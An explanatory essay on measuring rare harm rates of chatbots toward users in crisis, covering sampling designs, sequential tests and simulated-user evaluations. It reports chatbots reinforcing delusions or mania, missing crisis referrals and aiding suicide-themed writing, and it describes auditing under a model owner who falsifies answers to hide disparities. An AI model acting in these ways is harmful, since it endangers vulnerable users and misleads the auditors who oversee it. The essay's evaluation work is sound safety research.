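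Human labels were uncertain too. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If every response had a correct label and the clinicians erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. Clinicians would presumably agree more on easier conversations, and several can vote on each response. But researchers could not establish that a harm rate is below 1% using a single clinician's labels if they contained that much error.

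### The audit of the Ash chatbot

Stamatis and colleagues described their audit of Ash in enough detail for a reader to follow every step. They sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can offer crisis resources such as a hotline number, and a separate safety classifier shows a banner with such resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-injury.

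An LLM judge checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists reviewed each conversation that the judge flagged but the safety classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers counted a failure if there was a risk and neither layer had provided crisis resources.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
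| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed to involve risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources provided | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury and none involved suicide. In one, the user referred to self-injury only by an abbreviation in the last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair for at least the first two.

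Of the two failure rates that they report, the 0.015% describes how often a random conversation ends in a detected failure, and the 0.38% comes closer to the risk for a user in distress. The number of conversations that involved a risk is uncertain because the psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that the safety classifier had caught. If all of those were real cases, the judge found 536 conversations with a risk, and 0.56% of them were failures. If none were, the figure is 3.75%. The upper bounds are:

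| Denominator | Failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% | 0.039% |
| 800 flagged by the judge | 0.38% | 0.97% |
| 536 with a risk, if the safety classifier was always right | 0.56% | 1.4% |
| 80 confirmed by psychologists | 3.75% | 9.4% |

The audit detected no failures involving suicide, so the upper bound for suicide alone is 0.015% of all conversations. These bounds allow for chance but not for failures the audit could not detect, and Stamatis and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true failure rate.

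The largest gap is that, in this part of the study, the psychologists did not review the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If one in 1,000 of those contained a failure, the total would be about 22 failures instead of three. Running the judge four times gives limited protection, because a model that misses veiled language once will probably miss it again. The judge's instructions also excluded some cases, such as a user who was resisting an urge to self-harm and had ways of coping.

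The stricter rule in December makes the two batches hard to compare. It raised the share of reviewed conversations that really involved a risk from 16% to 51%, but it excluded conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, where failures may be more common. Stamatis and colleagues do not say how many of the September failures would have met the December rule. The fall from three failures to none could reflect a better product, a less sensitive audit or chance.

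The definition of failure leaves out other harms. A conversation counts as a success if the user saw a hotline number, even if Ash also said something harmful. The audit did not cover reinforced delusions or mania. Most of the paper's authors worked for Ash's developer, so people with a stake in the result helped choose the definition and the thresholds.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations would have addressed the largest gap. The separate review of 600 random conversations was too small, since its upper bound of 0.5% allows up to 100 failures in 20,000 conversations. If psychologists had read 3,000 of the 19,200 unflagged conversations and found no failures, the upper bound on failures among the 19,200 would have been about 19. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken one psychologist 100 hours.

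## Oversampling, adaptive sampling and stopping early

In a random sample, nearly all the labels go to conversations with people outside the rare group. A service can instead choose which conversations to label, and change that choice or stop early as results come in. This can save a lot of work, but the formulas for simple random samples no longer apply, and some of the published savings are for questions other than the group's harm rate.

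### Dividing the labels between strata

*Stratified sampling* splits the conversations into groups called strata, samples each stratum separately, and combines the results, weighting each by its stratum's real size. The classical rule for dividing the labels among strata is Neyman allocation, from 1934, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes (*TS-Neyman*, 2026).

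Suppose the service can tell who belongs to the group and can afford 2,000 labels. With a harm rate of 1% in the group and 0.1% outside it, the standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)), are 0.0995 and 0.0316. The best division depends on what the service wants to know:

| Quantity to estimate | Labels in proportion to | Labels from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm rate, simple version | Size | 2 |
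| Overall harm rate, Neyman allocation | Size × standard deviation | 6 |
| Gap between the group and other users | Standard deviation | 1,518 |
| The group's own harm rate | (all to the group) | 2,000 |

Neyman allocation triples the number of labelled conversations from the group, but only to six, which is too few to support a claim about the group. The rule minimises the error of the overall average, and so small a group hardly affects that average. A developer who reports that its sampling was "optimally allocated" may therefore have learned almost nothing about the people most at risk.

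Even for an overall average, the gain can be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to predict how much a larger model's results would vary within each stratum of a set of exam questions. Allocating labels using these predictions reduced the squared error to about 84% of what random sampling gave, compared with about 91% when labels were divided equally or by stratum size.

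Neyman allocation also needs each stratum's standard deviation before the service has the data to estimate it. The usual solution is to sample in waves and estimate the standard deviations from earlier waves. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) applies this to patient records and reports that the early estimates are unstable and that a stratum's next sample can shrink to zero. Suppose the first wave contains 100 of the group's conversations and the harm is rare, with a true rate of 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is harmful, in which case the estimated standard deviation is zero and the group gets no more labels. A minimum number of labels per stratum prevents this. *TS-Neyman* instead draws the standard deviation at random from values that are plausible given the data, so a stratum with no observed harm keeps getting some labels.

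### Screening before labelling

The service can run a classifier over many conversations and have people label only those it flags. With the classifier from the running example (90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity), screening 332,000 conversations flags about 630, of which 299 belong to the group. Reading the 630 takes about 21 hours, compared with nearly 10,000 hours for the 299,000 random conversations needed to find as many without the classifier.

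If all 299 members had harmless conversations, the upper bound of 1% covers only members whom the screen can find. If the other 10% all suffered harm, the harm rate in the whole group could be as high as

(90% × 1%) + (10% × 100%) = 10.9%.

A screen that flags more conversations misses fewer members but costs more labels. Each row below describes a design that finds 299 members on average, all with harmless conversations:

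| Sensitivity and specificity of the screen | Labels | Hours of reading | Bound for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99.9% | 630 | 21 | 10.9% |
| 99% and 99% | 3,300 | 110 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 30,200 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| No screen | 299,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

The last column is a worst case, since a screen is unlikely to miss exactly the members who were harmed. But it is optimistic in assuming that the service knows the sensitivity exactly. For most services the second row looks better than the first, because another 90 hours of reading removes most of the uncertainty about the missed members.

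### Weighting an uneven sample

Labelling some unflagged conversations as well would replace the worst-case assumption with data. Flagged conversations would still be far more likely to be sampled than unflagged ones, so the analysis would have to correct for this. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this by weighting each labelled conversation by one divided by its chance of selection, so a conversation with a 1% chance counts as 100 conversations.

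Suppose the service labels all 630 flagged conversations, which get a weight of 1, and one in 100 of the 331,000 unflagged ones, which get a weight of 100. This takes another 110 hours. About 33 of the unflagged conversations come from the group, and there is a 72% chance that the sample contains none of them, in which case the weighted estimate describes only the members the screen found. If the sample contains one, it counts for 100, while the group's 299 flagged conversations count for 1 each. If that one is harmful and the others are harmless, the estimated harm rate rises from zero to 100 ÷ 399, or 25%.

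The weighted estimate is close to right on average over many repetitions, but the service only gets to see one. Kish's formula for the effective sample size of a weighted sample shows how much precision the large weight costs:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 399² ÷ (299 + 100²) ≈ 15.

The 300 conversations from the group are worth about 15 equally weighted ones.

Weights that change gradually do less damage. Dobi and colleagues' Pinterest system selects items with a probability that rises with their number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps low-scoring items in the draw. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. The risk score affects only an item's chance of selection, and a separate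 model labels items as violating or not. If the risk score gets worse, the confidence interval should widen while the estimate stays right on average. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can reliably detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% of a policy area's usual rate.

When rates are very low, a few heavily weighted items can still distort the system's estimate for a day. Dobi and colleagues therefore show the effective sample size on their dashboards and keep the sampled items so that people can check the influential ones. On Pinterest, many people see the same image, so a single label counts towards the figures for every group that saw it. A chatbot developer would lose this advantage because a private conversation belongs to one user.

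A developer who doesn't know the selection probabilities should keep the samples separate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long records of real chats, contains 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether they require memory and 373 chosen because they do. It uses only the 1,227 to calculate every rate that describes ordinary traffic, because a pooled rate would describe neither population. If the service in the running example added its 630 flagged conversations to 1,000 random ones and ignored the weights, about 18% of its users would appear to belong to a group that makes up 0.1% of them.

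### Searching for the worst group

An auditor who does not know which group fares worst can start with all of them and gradually concentrate on the worst candidates. Statisticians study such searches as *multi-armed bandit* problems, named after slot machines, where each pull of an arm gives a little information about its payout. The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) uses a version called arm elimination to choose between combinations of language models. With groups as the arms, 20 groups and a budget of 30,000 labels, the search could go as follows:

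1. Label 500 conversations from each group, 10,000 in all, and calculate a lower and an upper bound on each group's harm rate. The bounds must be strict enough to hold jointly for all groups and both rounds.
2. Drop every group whose upper bound lies below another group's lower bound, since it cannot be the worst.
3. Spend the remaining 20,000 labels on the groups that are left, and compare their bounds again.

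Suppose group A has 50 harmful conversations out of 500, group B has 40, and the other 18 groups have ten or fewer each. A's lower bound is about 6%, so the auditor drops the other 18, whose upper bounds are 5% or less, and keeps B, whose upper bound is about 13%. The auditor then labels 10,000 more conversations from each of A and B. If their observed rates stay at 10% and 8%, the final intervals are 9.1% to 10.9% for A and 7.1% to 8.9% for B, so A is the worst group. If the auditor had spread all 30,000 labels evenly across the 20 groups, the two intervals would still overlap, and separating them would take about 170,000 labels.

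The search saves little when the groups are alike, because it has no groups to drop. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports this pattern for test runs allocated adaptively between prompts. On three benchmarks, the method needed 43% to more than 50% fewer responses than an even spread. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it saved almost nothing, since the model refused nearly all the prompts in the same way. A developer with a fairly safe model should expect similarly small savings. The search also works only if the auditor can find the members of every group. If each group has a share of 0.1%, finding the 500 conversations per group in step 1 requires screening about half a million.

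Another way to reduce the required sample is to test a quantity that is easier to test. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that testing whether the largest gap between any group and the average exceeds a threshold takes a random sample at least proportional to the number of groups. They propose testing a *tail average* instead, such as the average gap among the worst tenth of groups. The sample required for this grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Fewer observations are enough because the test measures how much rates vary between groups, which can be estimated from groups that happen to appear twice in the sample, without estimating any one group's rate. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, the required sample no longer depends on the number of groups.

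The tail average, like any other average, dilutes the effect of a single failing group. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted groups has a harm rate of 10% and the rest have 0.1%. The failing group is 9.8 percentage points above the average, but the average gap among the worst ten groups is only 1.1 points. The square-root result also describes only how the data required grows with the number of groups, and that requirement rises steeply as the gaps shrink. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee for a one-point tail average over the worst tenth of groups requires less data than testing the largest gap only once there are about a billion groups. The method therefore suits audits that look for large disparities across very many groups, but it is of little use for distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

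### Audits that choose their own questions

Active audits go further by choosing individual test inputs. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's AUC differs between two groups, where AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one. The method trains two small models to imitate the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest gap between the groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the two imitations disagree most, and repeats the process until their gaps are nearly equal.

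In a test on online comments, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. The audited model was a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made unfair, with a gap of about 0.14. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap between men and women was 0.045 or less. The method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. With a tolerance of 0.05, the saving in this second test was smaller, with 148 queries instead of 212.

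These savings don't carry over directly to rare groups. The researchers already had the correct label and the group for each of about 50,000 texts, so the savings were in queries to the model. For a rare group, finding the members and judging the responses takes the most effort. The reported numbers also mark when the average error over 20 runs fell below the tolerance, and an auditor can't observe this without knowing the true gap. The auditor has to rely on the interval between the two imitations instead. Hartmann and colleagues say this interval doesn't guarantee coverage when the imitations differ in design from the audited model, as they did for GPT-4.1-mini.

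A company might also recognise the audit and change its model's answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a model owner who watches the auditor's running estimate and alters answers to hide a disparity. It shows that an active audit can still succeed with a similar number of queries if each answer has less than a one-half chance of being corrupted, so the guarantee doesn't cover an owner who can falsify most answers.

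### Rare outputs and rare users

A language model usually generates its responses with some randomness, so the same message can get thousands of harmless responses and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response, but to 74% of them at least once when it generated 10,000 responses to each.

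To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers use importance sampling. They draw responses from an unsafe version of the model, which they build by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a response. The method needs about 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and 500 samples are enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors can't apply it to most commercial models.

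*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The algorithm explores the tree of possible responses word by word, starting with the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it cannot exceed the true probability. In one test on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an interval from zero to 5.2%. With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the tree search proved that the probability was at least four in ten million. This refutes a claim that the model never gives a harmful response, but it does not lower the upper bound of 5.2%.

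Both methods describe the responses to one given message. The group's harm rate is an average over all the messages its members send, so untested messages can make it high. Suppose the service takes 100 random messages from the group and establishes, with no error, that each has a 0.01% chance of a harmful response. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the group's messages could still be of a kind that the sample missed, and those could get a harmful response every time. The upper bound on the group's harm rate is therefore 2.96%. If the service had instead checked one response to each message and found them all harmless, the bound would have been 2.95%.

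The untested messages need not look unusual. *Estimating Tail Risks* used another model to reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from five in a trillion to 0.15%. The measured requests could be used to predict the highest risk among new ones, but the new ones were rewordings from the same pool. The paper leaves the messages of ordinary users to future work, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* does the same for distributions of prompts.

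### Why stopping at a good moment inflates error

Checking the result as labels arrive, and extending the sample if the model fails, makes it more likely that a model with too high a harm rate will pass. In the earlier example, a service that extends its sample from 299 to 473 conversations after finding one harmful conversation raises its chance of passing a model with a true harm rate of 1% from 5% to 7.6%. The chance rises to 9.3% if the service may also continue to 628 conversations and allow two harmful ones, and to 10.7% if it may then continue to 773 and allow three. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation, and never has to stop, is certain to get a false positive eventually.

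A *sequential test* allows for this in advance. Many recent ones work like a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of changes in statistical practice, describes the evidence as the winnings of a gambler in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true. Large winnings then count against the hypothesis. Here the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the group's harm rate is at least 1%, and expects it to be 0.1%:

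- Start with a stake of 1.
- After each harmless conversation, multiply it by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009.
- After each harmful conversation, multiply it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1.
- Stop and declare the rate below 1% when the stake reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At higher rates, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The service can therefore check after every conversation and stop at any time, and the risk of passing a model with a harm rate of 1% or more is still at most 5%.

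| Harmful conversations found | Group conversations needed, size fixed in advance | With the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

Being able to stop early requires 11% more data if no harm turns up, and more if some does. But the service doesn't have to guess in advance how many harmful conversations to allow. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 conversations on average, while the fixed test with 473 conversations fails 8% of such models.

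A model with a true rate of 0.5% is also acceptable, but under this rule it would pass only about half the time, however long the service continued, because the gambler bet on a much lower rate. Zhou and colleagues address this by updating the bet with an estimate from earlier observations. The guarantee still holds as long as each bet is placed before the next result is known.

The service can run the opposite bet at the same time, so that it can stop early if the model looks bad. This bet tests the hypothesis that the group's harm rate is at most 0.1%. Each harmful conversation multiplies the stake by 10, and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.991. The stake reaches 20 if the second harmful conversation occurs among the first 179. Both bets assume that the stated harm rate applies to each new conversation regardless of the earlier ones, so the service should use only one conversation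 per user.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one after each observation, that all hold at once with 95% confidence. One way to build it is to spread the gambler's stake over many possible harm rates and keep every rate against which the winnings are still below 20 times the stake. If the stake is spread according to a beta distribution with an average of 1%, the upper bound is 3.6% after 100 harmless conversations and falls below 1% after 473. With a sample size fixed in advance, the bound is 2.95% after 100 harmless conversations and falls below 1% after 299.

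The spread resembles a Bayesian prior, but choosing it poorly widens the bound without making it invalid. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also points out that Bayesian results are unaffected by early stopping only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses, although it is commonly believed that they always are.

Zhou and colleagues use a betting method that lets an auditor choose which group to sample next and when to stop. In a simulation based on science questions, an auditor who already knew the failing group could prove the failure with 15 to 25 observations. They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low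 agreement.

Passing such an audit proves much less than failing it. In the simulation, less effective auditing strategies often passed models that had a real failure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a pass shows general robustness only if the auditor would eventually have found any failure that existed. They also looked only for failing groups that made up at least 5% of the inputs, so even a perfect pass would not show whether a model fails on a group that makes up 0.1% of them.

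Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply a confidence sequence to a different quantity, the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure testers have not seen before. In their method, a gambler bets that this probability has fallen below a threshold, and testing stops when the winnings are large enough. Many failures are new at first, so the method spreads the stake over bets with different starting times, because those that start later avoid the early losses.

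They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. With a threshold of 10%, testing stopped after 3,045 sessions on average, all with correct labels. When a cheap judge labelled most sessions and the testers checked a random sample of its work, they needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. That trade-off suits a service with many conversations and few reviewers. The labels treated as correct in this experiment came largely from a stronger language model.

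The method also allows oversampling, with each new failure weighted by how common its kind of task is in real use relative to the test. But a higher maximum weight requires smaller bets, so one kind of task that the testers rarely sample can delay stopping for every kind.

A 10% threshold for all users does not protect a small group. If the group accounts for 0.1% of conversations, its undiscovered failures can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of seeing something new, so testing could stop before finding any of them. To learn about the group, the service would have to run the procedure on the group's conversations alone.

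## What tests with simulated users can and cannot bound

Before a developer releases a model, it has no production traffic to sample. Developers and outside testers therefore create the conversations themselves. Sometimes people write them. The company mpathic, for example, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Alternatively, a language model can play the vulnerable user, which is cheaper. Neither method exposes anybody in crisis to a failure. A test with a simulated user usually has four steps:

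1. The tester writes a *persona*, a description of the user. It might be someone who has slept three hours a night for a week, feels brilliant, and wants to put their savings into a new business.
2. A language model plays the persona and talks to the chatbot for a limited number of turns. A turn is one message from the user and one reply.
3. An LLM judge scores the conversation against written criteria.
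4. The tester repeats this with other personas and reports the share of conversations that were harmful.

A test with simulated users produces an estimated harm rate with a confidence interval, which narrows as the tester runs more conversations. But the estimate and its interval describe only the conversations that this simulator produces. They apply to real users only if the simulated conversations resemble theirs in every way that affects the harm rate.

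### One test result, two real harm rates

Suppose the service in the running example simulates 10,000 conversations with members of the group. In half of them the user talks openly about suicide, and in the other half only hints at it. The model handles every open conversation well but fails in 200 of the 5,000 with hints, or 4%. The simulated harm rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.3%.

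The real rate depends on how many of the group's real conversations contain only hints:

| | Real conversations with only hints | Real harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 5% | 5% × 4% = 0.2% |
| Scenario B | 80% | 80% × 4% = 3.2% |

The service tolerates a rate of 1%, so the model is acceptable in scenario A and far too harmful in scenario B. Both real rates lie outside the interval. A million simulated conversations would narrow the interval to between 1.97% and 2.03%, but still wouldn't show which scenario the service was in.

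A test that finds no harm also bounds only the simulated rate. If all 10,000 simulated conversations were harmless, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.03%. But if 5% of the group's real conversations are of a kind that the test lacks, such as conversations with hundreds of messages, all of that 5% could be harmful, so the upper bound on the real rate would be about 5%.

Testers tend to choose difficult cases, so the failure rate in simulation is often higher than the real one. OpenAI warns that its error rates on difficult mental health cases do not represent average production traffic, and Stamatis and colleagues found that test sets produced far more failures than real use of Ash did. But a developer can't assume the simulated rate is always too high.

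*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test with some features that raise the rate and others that lower it. The test combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action. It ran three conversations between each of the 30 resulting profiles and each of nine chatbots, 810 in all. Concerning behaviour was most severe with psychosis and mania, and it tended to increase as a conversation went on.

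The model that played the users, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to provoke a failure. It ended the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded, so the chatbot had no chance to recover. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, mentions that the software also let the model take back messages. All this makes failures more common than they would be with ordinary users. On the other hand, the profiles ruled out direct requests for instructions on self-harm, and no conversation lasted more than ten turns. One reviewer, in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), pointed out that some users, including people in recent tragedies, exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

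Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their results show a "risk floor". This is reasonable if it means that real users will meet kinds of failure that the 30 profiles did not reveal. But the simulated failure rate is not a lower bound on the real rate, which could be well below it because most users don't set out to make a chatbot fail.

### Counting personas instead of conversations

The largest test of this kind so far comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between AI models and 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The test covered 77 versions of models from eight developers, so each version had about 650 conversations on average, or about four per simulated user.

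If a model reinforces one simulated user's delusion, it will probably do so again when the same persona returns. The persona is therefore often the independent unit. The choice of unit greatly affects the upper bound that a clean result would give:

| Unit | Number | Upper bound if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, all versions together | 50,000 | 0.006% |
| Conversations with one version | 650 | 0.46% |
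| Simulated users | 157 | 1.9% |

The first row does not describe any particular model. The last row is the safest to use for a claim about one model, but it treats the 157 simulated users as a random sample from some population. Transluce designed many of these users as difficult edge cases, so even the 1.9% would not be a bound for real people in crisis.

SIM-VAIL's repeated conversations also add little information. Scores for the same profile and chatbot had an intraclass correlation of 0.75, which gives a design effect of 2.5 for three repeats. The 90 conversations with each chatbot then have an effective sample size of 36. Some of this correlation comes from differences between the nine chatbots, so the effective sample size for any one of them may be larger.

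Transluce went further than most testers in making its simulated users realistic. Axios' *Study* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce adjusted its simulated users to match these patterns more closely. This should make the conversations more lifelike, but the personas are still deliberately chosen rather than a random sample.

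Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The drop is large enough to be convincing, but multiplying the 36% by the number of real users with mania would not give a valid estimate of how many a chatbot has harmed, because the percentage depends on which 157 users Transluce chose to simulate.

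### Realistic is not the same as representative

Testers often ask clinicians whether the simulated users seem real. For SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated the realism of the simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 on average, and they called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. These ratings are good evidence that individual messages are plausible, but they do not show that the test contains each kind of message as often as real traffic does. In the example above, the real harm rate could still be 0.2% or 3.2% even if all 10,000 conversations were perfectly realistic.

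Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested one chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a different simulator and judge. Its original average score for concerning behaviour was 1.02 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10, with a stated margin of 0.03. When GPT-5 replaced Claude models as both the simulated user and the judge, the average rose to 1.9. The increase was about 30 times the stated margin, which covers only chance variation within one test design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score, but the researchers did not retest the other eight chatbots with GPT-5, so the new score cannot be compared directly with theirs.

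Another test, VERA-MH, comes from the mental health company Spring Health and covers suicide risk. Its validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), used ten personas. Three language models each played every persona with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation with a detailed form, and an LLM judge used the same form.

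In VERA-MH, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. In SIM-VAIL, two clinicians' scores for the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, and the judge's scores correlated with clinicians' at 0.49. These are different statistics and aren't directly comparable, but VERA-MH's raters had trained together and had specific criteria to apply, which probably helped them agree.

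The VERA-MH study supports the scoring more strongly than it supports the simulated users, which clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. With ten personas, a chatbot that handled all of them perfectly would still have an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

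### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

Human testers can also play the vulnerable user, and they can do so in the consumer apps. SIM-VAIL and most of Transluce's tests used the developers' APIs, which may lack safeguards that the apps have. Transluce checked and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts tested on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and is partly funded by companies whose products it tests. It found that ChatGPT generally refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals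 the institute considered warranted. ChatGPT also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five harms it treats as most severe.

These figures show that the misses are not freak events, at least for messages like the institute's prompts. Nobody has established that real teenagers write such messages in the same proportions, so we can't conclude that ChatGPT misses a quarter of real teenagers in crisis. The two rounds are comparable because they used the same prompts, but OpenAI also updated the model behind ChatGPT in August, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with the teen protections.

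The institute also tested whether parents receive an alert when a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It used more than a dozen new accounts, and none produced an alert. This small sample is enough to rule out a system that usually works. If each account had a 50% chance of producing an alert, a test of 13 accounts would produce none about once in 8,000 tries. The upper bound on the alert rate for new accounts like these is 21%.

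OpenAI disputes the result, saying that much of the testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). If so, those tests measured alerts on accounts that could not yet send them, and a larger sample tested the same way would not correct the error. Repeating the test a day after linking would show whether the delay explains the result.

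OpenAI's reply on crisis referrals is less persuasive. The company says its larger-scale data show an increase in the number of hotline resources displayed to users under 18. That number can rise because more teenagers are in distress, or because ChatGPT shows hotlines to more users who don't need them. To answer the institute, OpenAI would have to publish the share of warranted referrals that ChatGPT misses in real use.

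### Finding failures and comparing models

Simulated users are useful for discovering how a model fails. Transluce scored 14 behaviours, half of them exploratory ones it identified during the evaluation. For example, recent models still help with creative writing when details suggest the story is about the user's own suicide. A developer can act on this without knowing how often it happens, and one transcript is enough to disprove a claim that it never happens.

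Simulation also lets a tester replay a conversation with one thing changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. A study of real users could only show that bad replies tend to follow bad replies, not that one causes the other.

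The same control helps with comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each talk to the same 157 simulated users, and the old one fails with 46 of them and the new one with 34. If each model had talked to a different sample of users, the difference would not be significant. But suppose both models fail with the same 30 users, so that only the old model fails with another 16 and only the new model fails with another four. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The paired comparison is more sensitive because the 30 users with whom both models fail no longer add noise.

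Even so, the better model in a test can be the worse one in real use. Take the earlier example and add a second model that trades failures with hints for failures in open conversations:

| | Fails with hints | Fails in open conversations | Test, half of each | Real use, 5% hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.95% |

Model 2 wins the test, but in scenario A it would do almost ten times as much harm as model 1. A ranking avoids this problem only if the winner does at least as well as the other models with every kind of user. SIM-VAIL's results suggest the problem is realistic, because several chatbots' scores depended strongly on the simulated user's vulnerability and aim. Testers should therefore publish results for each kind of user as well as the average.

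### Reweighting simulated rates to real traffic

With results for each kind of conversation, a developer can replace the test's proportions with real ones:

real rate ≈ (real share of type 1 × simulated rate in type 1) + (real share of type 2 × simulated rate in type 2) + …

The real shares must come from production traffic, usually from the model being replaced. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the group's existing conversations and find that 20 contain only hints. The estimated harm rate for the new model is then 10% × 4%, or 0.4%. Allowing for chance in the real shares and in both simulated rates gives an upper bound of about 0.8%, provided that each of the 10,000 simulated conversations had its own persona.

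Reweighting requires reading only 200 of the group's conversations, while a direct test requires about 1,940 if the true rate is 0.5%. Reweighting needs fewer because a common feature of conversations is easier to estimate than a rare harm.

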